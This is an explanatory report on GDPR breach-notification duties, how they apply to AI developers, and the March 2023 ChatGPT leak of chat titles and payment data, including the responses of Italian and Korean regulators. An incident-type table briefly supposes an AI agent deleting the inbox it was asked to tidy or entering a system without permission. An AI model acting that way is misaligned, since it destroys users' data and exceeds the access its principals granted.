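# Can data-protection breach notification law bring AI developers' incidents to light?

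## What is breach notification, and why does it matter for AI developers?

Breach notification is a legal duty to tell a regulator, the people whose data were held, or both when an organisation discovers that personal data have been leaked, lost or accessed without authorisation. In the European Union, the duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The duty applies to chatbot companies in the same way as to hospitals and shops.

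That makes it an exception in the AI industry, where companies keep most records of their own failures to themselves. Developers know which safety problems came up while they were building a system and how it did in their internal tests, but they keep much of this information private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. The report also says that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge whether the industry's safety practices work.

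Outside assessments also suggest that AI developers are secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen developers on a hundred questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though part of the drop may be because the team replaced more than half of the questions and made some of the others stricter. Seven questions concern monitoring after release, including whether a developer discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse. Companies earned 43% of those points on average, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The 43% is not the share of incidents disclosed, because companies also earn points for running a bug bounty or giving users a way to send feedback. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave three of nine companies a grade in the B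 range for information sharing and the other six D+ or lower.

Even less is published about incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or running code with little supervision. Researchers who examined thirty agents found published security incidents or concerns for only five, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Some of the other twenty-five may have had nothing to report, but an outsider can't tell.

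AI developers disclose little about their failures, but the law has for years required them to report one kind, personal data breaches, normally within 72 hours. The best-known test of how much this duty brings to light is the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. That leak figured in a fine that Italy's regulator imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and a court annulled in 2026.

### The basic terms of data-protection law

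A dental practice in Milan gives new patients a privacy notice because of the GDPR. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so they include the practice's appointment book and a note that one patient always pays late. The practice is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The software company that keeps its appointments is a *processor*, because it handles them on the practice's behalf.

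Suppose a laptop full of patient files disappears from the reception desk. The practice must notify its *supervisory authority*, the national data-protection regulator, which in Italy is the Garante. If hackers break into the software company instead, Article 33 requires that company to tell the practice "without undue delay" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 33 GDPR*), and the practice then notifies the Garante.

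The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU supervisory authorities, issues common guidance so that national regulators treat similar breaches the same way. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) give the loss or theft of a device holding a customer database as one example of a breach.

An AI developer can be either a controller or a processor. A company that runs a chatbot for the public is the controller of its users' names, email addresses and conversations. When a bank builds its customer service on the same company's model, the bank will usually be the controller and the developer a processor. In that case, the developer reports a breach to the bank, and the bank reports it to the regulator.

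Breach notification starts with a *personal-data breach*, which is a breach of security that leads, by accident or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The EDPB distinguishes breaches of confidentiality, where someone sees data they shouldn't, from breaches of integrity, where someone wrongly changes the data, and breaches of availability, where the data are lost or nobody can open them. Ransomware that encrypts the only copy of a patient list is therefore a breach even if the attackers never read the list.

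The GDPR requires notification only for personal-data breaches, which the EDPB explains are one kind of security incident. If a burglar takes a dentist's drills but leaves the patient files, the practice has nothing to notify. This limit matters a great deal for AI developers, because some of the things they would least like to lose are not personal data.

### From California to the GDPR

In 2002 hackers got into the payroll database of California's state controller, which held personal and financial information about thousands of employees, including state legislators. According to the employment law firm Littler, the breach went unreported for several weeks after it was detected. The California Legislature responded by passing *SB 1386* (2002). The governor approved it that September, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. In *New California Law Requires Notification of Security Breaches Involving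 Personal Information*, Altorelli and Lindsey (2003) told their business clients that it was the first law of its kind.

The California law required state agencies, companies and nonprofits that held data on Californians, wherever their offices were, to tell those residents when an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted information. It covered only a name together with one of a short list of details, such as a Social Security number or driver's licence number, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Security Breach Notification Law Goes into Effect July 1, 2003* (2003). The aim was to combat identity theft, since people who know their number has been exposed can watch their bank accounts. A leaked chatbot conversation, however intimate, would not have been covered unless it contained one of those numbers.

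The original law also gave officials little role. A 2011 amendment added the duty to notify California's Attorney General, according to *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

Europe adopted breach notification later and in stages. The EU's 1995 data-protection directive contained no specific duty to notify breaches. The EU then imposed one on telecoms providers, and some countries went further. The Netherlands required reports of all personal-data breaches, while Germany and Italy extended the duty to certain other kinds of controller. The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive and made notification mandatory for every controller, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. It also reversed California's original order, requiring controllers to tell the supervisory authority first, and the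 people affected only if the risk to them is high. The GDPR calls the report to the authority *notification* and the message to the people affected *communication*.

The duty has two purposes. The first, shared with California's law, is to let people protect themselves by changing a password, cancelling a card or distrusting an email that contains their personal details. The second is to let a regulator check the controller's security. The EDPB calls notification a "tool enhancing compliance". An authority that receives a notification can advise the controller on whether to warn people, or order it to warn them. A controller that fails to report a breach risks a fine.

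Neither purpose involves telling the general public how a technology fails. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, provides a framework for comparing this duty with other reporting systems. The framework's seven dimensions include the policy goal, who submits and who receives reports, and whether harm must already have happened. Under the GDPR, a risk to people is enough to require notification, even if nobody has been harmed yet. But the duty's goal is much narrower than AI safety. An official at a data-protection authority who receives a notification from an AI developer will ask whose data got out and what the company is doing for those people, but judging whether the model itself is dangerous is usually not part of the official's job.

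### How an AI incident becomes known

An incident at an AI developer can come to light because the company discloses it voluntarily, an insider or journalist reveals it, an outside researcher finds it, or a law requires the company to report it.

An advantage of voluntary disclosure is that the company knows the most about the incident. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes incident response as work led mainly by the developer's own technical, legal and security teams, with outside lawyers and forensic consultants where needed. The people with the fullest account of what went wrong therefore tend to work for the company, and they have reasons not to share it. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could expose a developer to liability and lawsuits, whereas publishing a model's abilities helps to sell it. The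 Forum is wary of "overly broad mandatory reporting triggers". A company that volunteers an incident also chooses when to disclose it and how to describe it.

Journalists and insiders don't have that reason to stay quiet, and much of the public record depends on them. The databases that researchers use to count AI incidents draw on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many cases from large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 such incidents. A developer with many incidents in one of these databases may have failed more often than its rivals, or may just be covered by more reporters.

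Outside researchers find open databases and prompts that make chatbots reveal what they should not. Some developers encourage this work with a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reported flaws. But researchers can test only the systems they can access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Incidents involving those internal systems are hard for outsiders to discover.

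Breach notification belongs to the last route, compulsion by law, as do newer duties written specifically for AI. The law requires a report to an authority, which is different from publication.

In practice, an incident can come to light by several routes at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the law was responsible. Suppose a researcher finds a developer's customer database open to the internet and emails the company. The company closes it, notifies the supervisory authority the next day and publishes a blog post, and newspapers report the story by the weekend. The company has complied with the law, but the public would probably have heard anyway. To credit the law, one would have to know that the company would otherwise have kept quiet, and outsiders seldom have evidence of that. The answer also depends on the audience, because the regulator may have learned of the incident from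 the notification while everyone else learned of it from the press.

### What a developer might have on record

An AI incident is an event at an AI developer, or caused by its system, that did harm or breached security or safety rules. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm. Neither term has a settled meaning. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm", while the OECD's definition requires actual harm, so two companies with identical logs could honestly report different numbers of incidents.

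The log itself might contain entries of these kinds:

| Kind of incident | What an entry might describe | Who outside could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of user data | A bug shows one customer another customer's chat history | The customer who sees it |
| Theft of code or model weights | An intruder copies the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Hardly anyone, unless the thief publishes or uses them |
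| Harmful output | A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or invents a crime and pins it on a real person | The user, and perhaps the person named |
| Misbehaviour by an agent | An agent with the task of tidying an inbox deletes it, or enters a system without permission | The owner of the inbox or system |
| Failed safety test | A model under test helps with a weapon when it should refuse | Nobody, until the company publishes the result |
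| Near miss | An engineer finds an unlocked database before any stranger does | Nobody |

The right-hand column partly explains the secrecy. Customers complain about leaks and bad answers, and some talk to reporters, but a failed test involves no customer who could do so.

Even the company's own log will be incomplete, because a developer can record only what somebody notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI cloud service incidents studied. Near misses are the most likely to go unrecorded. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect them as evidence of hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

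The kinds also overlap, which matters when a law applies to only some of them. An intruder who copies a developer's source code may also copy a file of customer emails. The code is a trade secret, but the company may have to notify the regulator because the emails are personal data.

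## What must a company do under the GDPR when personal data are breached?

Suppose a chatbot company updates its website at nine on a Tuesday morning, and a bug in the update shows some users other people's conversations when they open their chat history. An engineer fixes the bug at three that afternoon, but by then strangers have been able to see the conversations of 5,000 users.

The GDPR gives the company up to three duties. It must record the breach in an internal register, however small the risk. It must notify the supervisory authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the 5,000 users if the risk to them is likely to be high. On Tuesday afternoon the company may not know whom it must notify, because it may not know whether anyone read the conversations or what they contained.

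### What counts as a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) defines a personal-data breach. The definition covers accidents, and the EDPB counts failures in a company's own processing as security incidents, along with outside attacks. The chatbot company's incident is therefore not excluded just because nobody attacked the website.

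The bug caused a breach of confidentiality because strangers could see the conversations. It would also have caused a breach of integrity if it had overwritten some users' messages, and a breach of availability if it had permanently deleted them, since one event can be all three kinds of breach.

Availability is less clear-cut than the other two, because even a temporary loss of access can count as a breach. A hospital that can't open its patient records for a few hours may have to cancel operations, so the EDPB treats the outage as a possible risk to patients. A media company that can't send its newsletter for a few hours is unlikely to have put anyone at risk. An afternoon's chatbot outage is usually closer to the newsletter case, and downtime for planned maintenance is not a breach.

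A flaw in the software isn't always a breach either. One of the EDPB's examples is a web-hosting company whose faulty code lets any user open any other user's account details, much like the chatbot bug. If there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, a notifiable breach may not have occurred, although the flaw probably belongs in the register or raises questions about the company's security. Good access logs may therefore help the chatbot company show that no user opened a stranger's conversation, which would be much harder to show without logs.

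### When the 72 hours start

Article 33 requires the controller to notify the authority "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. In the EDPB's view, a controller becomes aware when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The 72 hours run from then, even if the bug that caused the breach went live earlier.

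Suppose a user emails the company at eleven on Tuesday with a screenshot of a stranger's conversation about a divorce. The EDPB regards clear evidence from an outsider as enough to make a controller aware of a breach, so the company has until eleven on Friday to notify the regulator. If the user had written only that the chat history looked odd, the company could have taken a short time to investigate, and the 72 hours would have started when its engineers confirmed the leak.

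A company can't gain time by ignoring an alert. The EDPB expects the first investigation to begin as soon as possible, and warns that a controller that is slow to act on an alert may have failed to notify under Article 33. Under the GDPR, companies should also have the technical means to find out quickly whether a breach has happened. Still, Article 33 sets no limit on how old a breach can be. A company that discovers in June that its database has been open since January can still notify the authority on time, though the authority may well ask why it took five months to notice.

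A company can report a breach after the 72-hour deadline if it gives reasons for the delay. For instance, a company that discovers several breaches in quick succession can report them together once it understands how far they go, if they expose the same type of data in the same way. The EDPB says late notification shouldn't become a habit.

The timing is different when the AI developer is a processor, for instance when it handles data for a bank's customer service. The GDPR doesn't set a deadline in hours for the developer to report a breach to the bank. The developer doesn't assess the risk before reporting, because that is the bank's job. The bank's own 72 hours start, in principle, when the developer informs it of the breach.

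One bug may affect hundreds of a developer's business clients. The developer must report the details to each client, which then decides whether to notify an authority. Two clients could reach different conclusions about the same bug, perhaps because one runs a clinic and the other sells furniture. Their contracts can authorise the developer to notify on their behalf, but the clients remain legally responsible. Authorities may therefore receive many reports about the same bug, or only a few.

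### What goes into the notification

Article 33(3) lists the minimum contents of the notification. The company must describe the nature of the breach, including, where possible, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records involved. It must name its data protection officer (the person who oversees its compliance with privacy law) or another contact. It must describe the likely consequences and what it has done or plans to do about them.

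On Thursday the chatbot company might write that a software bug exposed the conversations of about 5,000 users, some of whom had discussed their health. It might add that the users could be embarrassed or blackmailed, that an engineer has fixed the bug, and that staff are still checking who opened which conversations. The numbers can be approximate, and Article 33(4) lets the company send the remaining information in phases as it learns more. The EDPB recommends that the company say in its first report that more information will follow.

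There is no penalty for reporting a breach that turns out to be a false alarm. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports the loss of a USB stick with customer data on it, later finds the stick misfiled in its own office, and asks the authority to amend the notification. A company that waits until it is certain a breach has occurred may miss the deadline.

The list in Article 33(3) doesn't explicitly require the company to report the cause of the breach or why its tests missed the bug. An authority can demand those details later, and the EDPB says the company's internal register should include the causes. But a notification that meets only the minimum could do little to help an engineer at another chatbot company avoid the same mistake.

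### When the company can leave the authority out

A controller can use the exemption for low-risk breaches only if it can demonstrate that a risk to people is unlikely, according to Recital 85 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The chatbot company therefore can't stay silent just because it has seen no evidence of harm. The EDPB says a controller should notify when in doubt.

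The risks include identity theft, fraud, discrimination, financial loss and damage to someone's reputation. The company must consider how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The factors the EDPB lists include the type of breach, the sensitivity and volume of the data, how easily someone could identify the people affected, how many there are and whether they include children.

These factors depend heavily on context. The EDPB points out that a list of customers who get regular deliveries is fairly harmless, but a list of those who have paused deliveries while on holiday is useful to burglars. Disclosing a name and address seldom does much damage, but it can if an adoptive parent's details reach the child's birth parent.

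Chatbot conversations carry a higher risk on several of the factors. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and failing marriages. A conversation may identify its author even without a name attached, because someone who wants help with a resignation letter will usually paste in the letter. The 5,000 users also don't know who saw their conversations, and the EDPB considers the potential risk greater when data are in the hands of people whose intentions are unknown.

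The company still only has to record some breaches in its register. If a thief steals an encrypted laptop but can't read the data because the key is safe, and the company has a backup, it need not notify. If someone later obtains the key or finds a weakness in the encryption software, the company has to reassess the risk and may have to notify.

A trustworthy recipient can also remove the risk. If an employee emails customer data to a regular supplier by mistake, the company may know the supplier well enough to trust it to delete the file. The EDPB accepts that such trust can make notification unnecessary, but the company must still record the breach in its register. The chatbot company can hardly claim to have this kind of trust in thousands of anonymous users.

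The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2022) gives companies eighteen more worked cases, all invented. The law firm Wyrick Robbins, in *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB’s Final Guidelines*, found them representative of real breaches but called the guidance only "(somewhat) helpful". The first four cases all involve ransomware and differ in whether the victim had a proper backup, whether the attackers also copied the data and whether the victim was a hospital.

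Under the EDPB's main guidelines, a company need not notify anyone if ransomware only encrypts the data and the company quickly restores them from a backup. If the company has no backup, it must notify when the attack is likely to have consequences for people. When a cyberattack makes a hospital's medical records unavailable for 30 hours, the hospital must notify the authority and tell its patients.

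### When the company must tell its users

Article 34 requires a controller to tell the people affected only if a breach is likely to result in a high risk, partly so that people don't receive so many warnings that they stop reading them. The threshold is lower than it may sound, because the EDPB says that the controller should consider damage likely if the data reveal someone's health, sex life, religion or political opinions. Some of 5,000 people's chatbot conversations will almost certainly touch on one of these subjects.

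The message has to describe the breach in clear and plain language, along with its likely consequences, the company's response and a contact for questions. It should also help people protect themselves, for example by advising them to change a password they had pasted into a chat. The company should normally send it directly, such as by email or text message, and separately from any newsletter. The EDPB says that a press release or corporate blog post alone isn't an effective way to tell people. An AI developer that publishes a frank account of a leak on its website may therefore still have to notify its users directly.

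The company must send this message to users without undue delay, but the 72-hour limit does not apply to it. If the danger is immediate, the company may have to write to users even before it notifies the authority. It can delay the message if the police advise that an early warning would harm their investigation.

Article 34 has three exceptions:

- The company had protected the data beforehand, for example with encryption, so that strangers can't read them.
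- The company has acted since the breach to ensure that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. It might have found the one person who downloaded the data and stopped that person before they could do anything with them.
- Contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. The company must then make a public announcement or do something equally effective.

None of these exceptions would help the chatbot company much. The bug displayed the conversations as readable text, and fixing it stops further exposure but doesn't undo the exposure of conversations that people have already read. The company presumably has its users' email addresses, so it could contact them directly. The third exception might apply to a chatbot that people can use without an account, but the company would then have to tell the public.

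The EDPB hasn't ruled on this invented leak, but its guidance suggests roughly the following outcomes. Each breach also goes into the register.

| What the company finds | Notify the authority? | Tell the users? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs show that nobody opened a stranger's conversation | Probably not | No |
| Only a trusted supplier's staff opened any, and they have deleted their copies | Probably not | No |
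| Strangers opened conversations, but these contained only recipe requests and no names | Yes, unless the company can show that a risk is unlikely | Probably not |
| The logs are missing, so the company can't tell who read what | Yes | Yes, if the contents were sensitive enough to make a high risk likely |
| Strangers read conversations that name users and describe their illnesses | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger posts such conversations online | Yes | Yes, and urgently |

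The number of users is 5,000 in every row. A larger number generally makes a breach more serious, but leaking a single conversation can be enough to require both notification and communication if it would put the user who wrote it in danger. The six hours matter mainly because they gave more people time to see the data.

### Which authority to notify

If the chatbot company has its European headquarters in Dublin, it notifies Ireland's Data Protection Commission, even if most of the 5,000 users live in Spain. Under this rule, known as the one-stop-shop, a company with a main establishment in the EU answers chiefly to one lead authority for cross-border processing. The rule later came up in the dispute between OpenAI and the Garante. In its notification, the company should list the other countries where people are likely to have been affected.

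A company in San Francisco with no EU establishment doesn't get this convenience. The GDPR still applies to it if it offers its chatbot to people in the EU, and it usually has to appoint a representative in an EU country as a contact for the authorities and users. But a representative doesn't count as an establishment, so the EDPB says the company must notify the authority of every country where affected users live. If the 5,000 users live in fourteen countries, it has to notify in all fourteen within the same 72 hours. The maximum is thirty countries, the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

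Regulators used to give different advice. In February 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, recommended that such a company notify the authority in the country where its representative was established. The EDPB endorsed that advice in May 2018, then reversed it in version 1.0 of Guidelines 9/2022, adopted on 10 October 2022. It invited comments on the revised paragraph until 29 November. It adopted the final text, version 2.0, on 28 March 2023 and published it on 4 April, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *EU Supervisory Authorities Clarify Breach Notification Requirements*.

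The new rule first appeared in the draft, and Version 2.0 is its final form. The EDPB (2023) kept the duty to notify every authority but changed the wording about the representative. The draft said that notifications should follow the mandate the company gave its representative. The final version makes the company responsible for them, though the representative can help if the written mandate says so.

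These dates matter because the ChatGPT leak also happened in March 2023. If the EDPB only clarified what the GDPR had always required, a company without an EU establishment already had to notify every authority concerned. The EDPB (2023) takes this view, saying its update aligned the guidelines with the GDPR, which provides no one-stop-shop for such companies. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidance on Personal Data Breach Notifications* instead describes a change of policy. It calls the GDPR ambiguous because the articles on authorities' competence don't expressly cover companies outside the EU.

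The EDPB's reading fits the text better, because Article 55 makes each authority competent on its own territory and Article 56 creates a lead authority only for companies with an establishment in the EU. But Article 33 refers to "the supervisory authority" in the singular, and for more than four years regulators themselves had recommended notifying just one. A company that followed their advice had a reasonable excuse, at least until the October 2022 draft.

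Companies complained about the burden of the new rule. McCann FitzGerald noted that the authorities had no standard form and that a company would have to prepare notifications in several languages. The minutes of the EDPB's *77th Plenary meeting* (2023) record similar objections from the consultation. The members still adopted the rule unanimously, and agreed to publish a list of each authority's contact details and accepted languages. Under the rule, a company with no EU establishment may have to notify many more regulators directly than a company with an office in Dublin would for the same leak.

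### Who checks the company's judgement

The chatbot company makes the first risk assessment itself. If it decides that a risk is unlikely, it records the breach in its register and need not tell anyone outside the company.

Article 33(5) requires the company to document the facts of every breach, its effects and the steps taken to remedy it. This record is meant to let an authority later check a decision not to notify, and the EDPB recommends that the company also record its reasons for that decision. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping these records, but an authority can ask to see them and can fine a company that failed to document a breach properly. Under Article 58, the authority can also demand other information, carry out audits and get access to the company's premises.

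A data protection officer may also act as a check inside the company. Some companies must appoint one, including those whose core business requires regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The EDPB wants the officer involved from the start of any breach. But the company still makes the decision to notify, and the officer is bound by secrecy or confidentiality.

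Users who know of a breach can make it harder for a company to leave it unreported. The person who emailed the screenshot of the divorce conversation could also send it to a supervisory authority with a complaint, or to a newspaper. The EDPB notes that an authority may investigate the company's security if it learns of an unreported incident by other means.

Once an authority knows about a breach, it can also review the company's decision about telling users. If the chatbot company notifies the authority but decides that the risk isn't high, the authority can disagree and order it to write to all 5,000 users. A decision not to notify the authority is harder to check, because an authority that never hears of the breach has little reason to ask for the register.

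Fines are meant to deter companies from failing to report breaches. Under Article 83(4), the maximum fine for violating Article 33 or 34 is 10 million euros or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2% limit applies once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so a developer with a turnover of 5 billion euros could be fined up to 100 million. If an authority orders a company to tell its users about a breach and the company refuses, the maximum doubles to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover.

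Reporting a breach doesn't protect a company from a fine, because the notification may lead the authority to discover poor security, which is a separate infringement. But under Article 83(2), authorities must consider how they learned of an infringement when deciding on a fine, and in particular whether the company reported it. A company that hides a breach and gets caught may be held liable both for failing to report it and for poor security. Whether that persuades a company to report depends on how likely it thinks it is to get caught and how large a fine it expects. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter 450,000 euros for failing to notify a breach promptly and document it, according to the compliance vendor CookieLawInfo. That was less than a twentieth of the 10 million euros that the law allows even for a small company.

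## What happened in the March 2023 ChatGPT breach, and who was told?

Early on Monday 20 March 2023, ChatGPT began showing some users the titles of strangers' conversations. It also showed some paying subscribers other subscribers' names and billing details. OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that Thursday. By then users had posted screenshots of the leak and the press had covered it.

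Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's post *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, published on 24 March, and *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, later fined the company. The two documents agree on when the leak happened, but the Garante's decision contains two different accounts of the cause.

### What the bug exposed

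The leak lasted from 1 a.m. Pacific time, when OpenAI made a change to its servers, until 10 a.m. At 7:50 a user told the company that something was wrong with ChatGPT. OpenAI took the chatbot offline and fixed the problem the same day. In its public log of the incident, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), OpenAI reported an outage and missing chat histories but did not mention that users had seen each other's data.

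The leak was most visible in ChatGPT's sidebar of past conversations, where some users found titles they didn't recognise. One Reddit user's list included "Chinese Socialism Development" and conversations in Mandarin, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories* (2023).

It is less clear how much of the conversations strangers could read. On the Tuesday, OpenAI told Bloomberg that users had not been able to open the chats themselves. By Friday, it said the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible if both users were active at around the same time. The Garante describes the leak more broadly, saying it exposed some users' chats and registration details.

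The bug exposed payment details in two ways. Some subscription confirmation emails went to the wrong people and showed another customer's card type and the last four digits of the card number. Subscribers who opened the "Manage my subscription" page might have seen someone else's name, email address, billing address and card expiry date. OpenAI said the bug never exposed full card numbers.

The company estimated that the bug might have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during those nine hours. It believed that the number whose details had reached a stranger was "extremely low", because someone had to open a misdirected email or visit the subscription page at the wrong moment. It said the same thing could have happened before 20 March, but it had not confirmed any cases.

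The 1.2% doesn't include everyone whose chat titles leaked. OpenAI's post doesn't limit that part of the leak to subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that "a small percentage of users" had been able to see other people's titles. The Garante nevertheless treated the incident as affecting only paying users, 440 of them in Italy. That figure probably leaves out Italians on the free version whose titles appeared in a stranger's sidebar.

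### How one user's data reached another

OpenAI keeps copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, so that its servers don't have to query the main database for every request. In 2023 the servers connected to Redis through redis-py, an open-source library. The library kept a pool of connections open and reused each one for many users.

The bug could occur when ChatGPT's server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer. The connection returned answers strictly in order, so the leftover answer stayed in it, and the next user's request could pick it up.

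Usually the leftover data were the wrong type, and the user got an error message. Occasionally they matched the type the server expected, so the page displayed a stranger's details as if they were the user's own. OpenAI's change at 1 a.m. caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave the bug many more chances to occur.

OpenAI told the Garante that the bug had been unknown until then. But on 17 March, three days before the leak, a developer had publicly described the flaw in *Off by 1*, a report on the code-sharing site GitHub (drago-balto, 2023). The report warned that cancelling a command could leave a connection in an unsafe state. This doesn't show that OpenAI knew of the flaw, since a large service depends on many software libraries and three days is a short time to notice one report.

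The first fix was also incomplete. A follow-up report on redis-py's GitHub page, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state*, identified the flaw as the one behind the ChatGPT outage and said the fix covered only some kinds of command. Its script reproduced the fault on a single Redis server. OpenAI had said the bug appeared only with Redis Cluster, which spreads the load over several servers, so the flaw seems to have affected more set-ups than the company thought.

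According to the Garante's decision, OpenAI attributed the breach to the open-source bug in its answers of May 2023. In its findings, however, the Garante blames the configuration of OpenAI's own traffic-distribution systems. It writes that errors in a few lines of code duplicated some pairs of prompts and answers and sent them to other users' queues.

OpenAI's and the Garante's accounts may describe the same fault. In both, answers ended up in the wrong queue and OpenAI responded by adding redundant checks. But the accounts differ on whose software was faulty and which data got mixed up, and the Garante has blacked out part of its technical explanation. OpenAI's account is more detailed, and the GitHub reports confirm that the library had such a flaw. Even in OpenAI's account, a change it made to its server triggered the leak.

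### Who learned what, and when

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 March | A user alerts OpenAI at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time. Others post images of strangers' chat titles on Reddit and Twitter. |
| 21 March | OpenAI tells Bloomberg that it briefly disabled ChatGPT to fix the error. |
| 22 March | Altman acknowledges a "significant issue" on Twitter. |
| 23 March | OpenAI notifies Ireland's Data Protection Commission. |
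| 24 March | OpenAI publishes its post, which reveals the exposure of payment data, and emails the users who may be affected. |
| 30 March | The Garante, which has learned of the leak from the press, issues an emergency order against OpenAI. |
| 4 April | The Garante asks OpenAI about the breach, among other things. OpenAI replies on 19 May. |
| 13 April | Ireland's authority asks OpenAI for more information. OpenAI replies on 27 April. |
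| 27 July | South Korea's regulator announces a fine. |

If the 72 hours started with the user's message, they ran out at 2:50 p.m. Dublin time on Thursday 23 March. The Garante accepts that OpenAI notified the Irish authority in time, but OpenAI did not notify the Garante. OpenAI says it told the Irish authority how many people in the EU the leak might have affected, broken down by country, including the 440 in Italy.

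OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, which it formally created a few days after the leak. It says it assumed the Irish authority would pass the information on to the other authorities. Whether telling the Irish authority was enough later became an issue in the Italian case.

The Garante opened its inquiry on its own initiative after reading about the leak in the press. Its president issued the emergency order alone, and the full authority ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT.

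When the Garante announced the order on 31 March, it recalled the breach of users' conversations and payment information, as the Italian news agency AGI reported in AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). But the order itself was about other matters. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds:

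- OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

A failure to report the breach was not among them. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, none of which concerned breach reporting. They included publishing a better privacy notice and asking users their age. The leak had drawn the regulator's attention to ChatGPT, but the regulator acted on problems that would have existed without the leak.

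Afterwards, on 4 April, the Garante asked OpenAI about the breach, how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about their data and how it kept out children under 13. Ireland's authority, which had received the notification on 23 March, sent its own request for information three weeks later.

### South Korea's fine

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that the leak during the same nine hours had exposed the payment details and email addresses of 687 Korean users. In July it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800, or roughly four dollars per user), according to The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2023).

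OpenAI was fined for failing to report the leak to the Korean regulator. The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* explains that Korean law required a report within 24 hours of the company becoming aware of the leak. If OpenAI became aware when the user wrote in at 7:50, the deadline passed late on Tuesday evening in Seoul. A copy of the notification it sent to Ireland on Thursday would then have arrived more than a day late.

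The commission did not penalise OpenAI for poor security. After meetings with technical experts, it attributed the leak to an unknown bug in open-source software and concluded that the company had not neglected the protection generally expected. It recommended that OpenAI inspect its systems and take steps to prevent another leak.

As in Italy, the inquiry went well beyond the breach. Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023), which draws on the commission's press release, reports that OpenAI had no privacy policy in Korean and let children sign up at 13, although Korean law required a guardian's consent for anyone under 14. The commission also asked where the Korean-language training data came from and what OpenAI had done about legal and ethical concerns while building its models. Many of OpenAI's answers were too general for the commission to make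 a thorough assessment.

### What the law caused

Users brought the leak of chat titles to light, not breach notification law. They published the evidence on Monday, three days before OpenAI notified anyone. *‘We feel awful about this’* (Griffin, 2023), an article in the *Independent*, covered both their reports and Altman's admission on Wednesday. Regulators also heard about the leak from public sources. Italy's Garante learned of it from the press, and the Korean commission opened its inquiry after OpenAI's public notice and media reports.

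The exposure of payment data is a harder case, because OpenAI disclosed it to the public only on Friday, a day after it notified Ireland. The company says both the post and the emails were voluntary, because it had assessed the risk to users as low and so, in its view, Article 34 did not oblige it to tell them. The Garante suggested in its charges that the emails amounted to an admission of high risk. OpenAI had reason to reject that reading, since a high risk would have made the emails compulsory.

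The law may have had an influence. OpenAI had to work out who was affected to give the Irish authority a count for each country, so by Thursday it probably had most of the list of users to notify. It also knew that an authority with this information could order it to write to users, so it had less to gain from keeping quiet.

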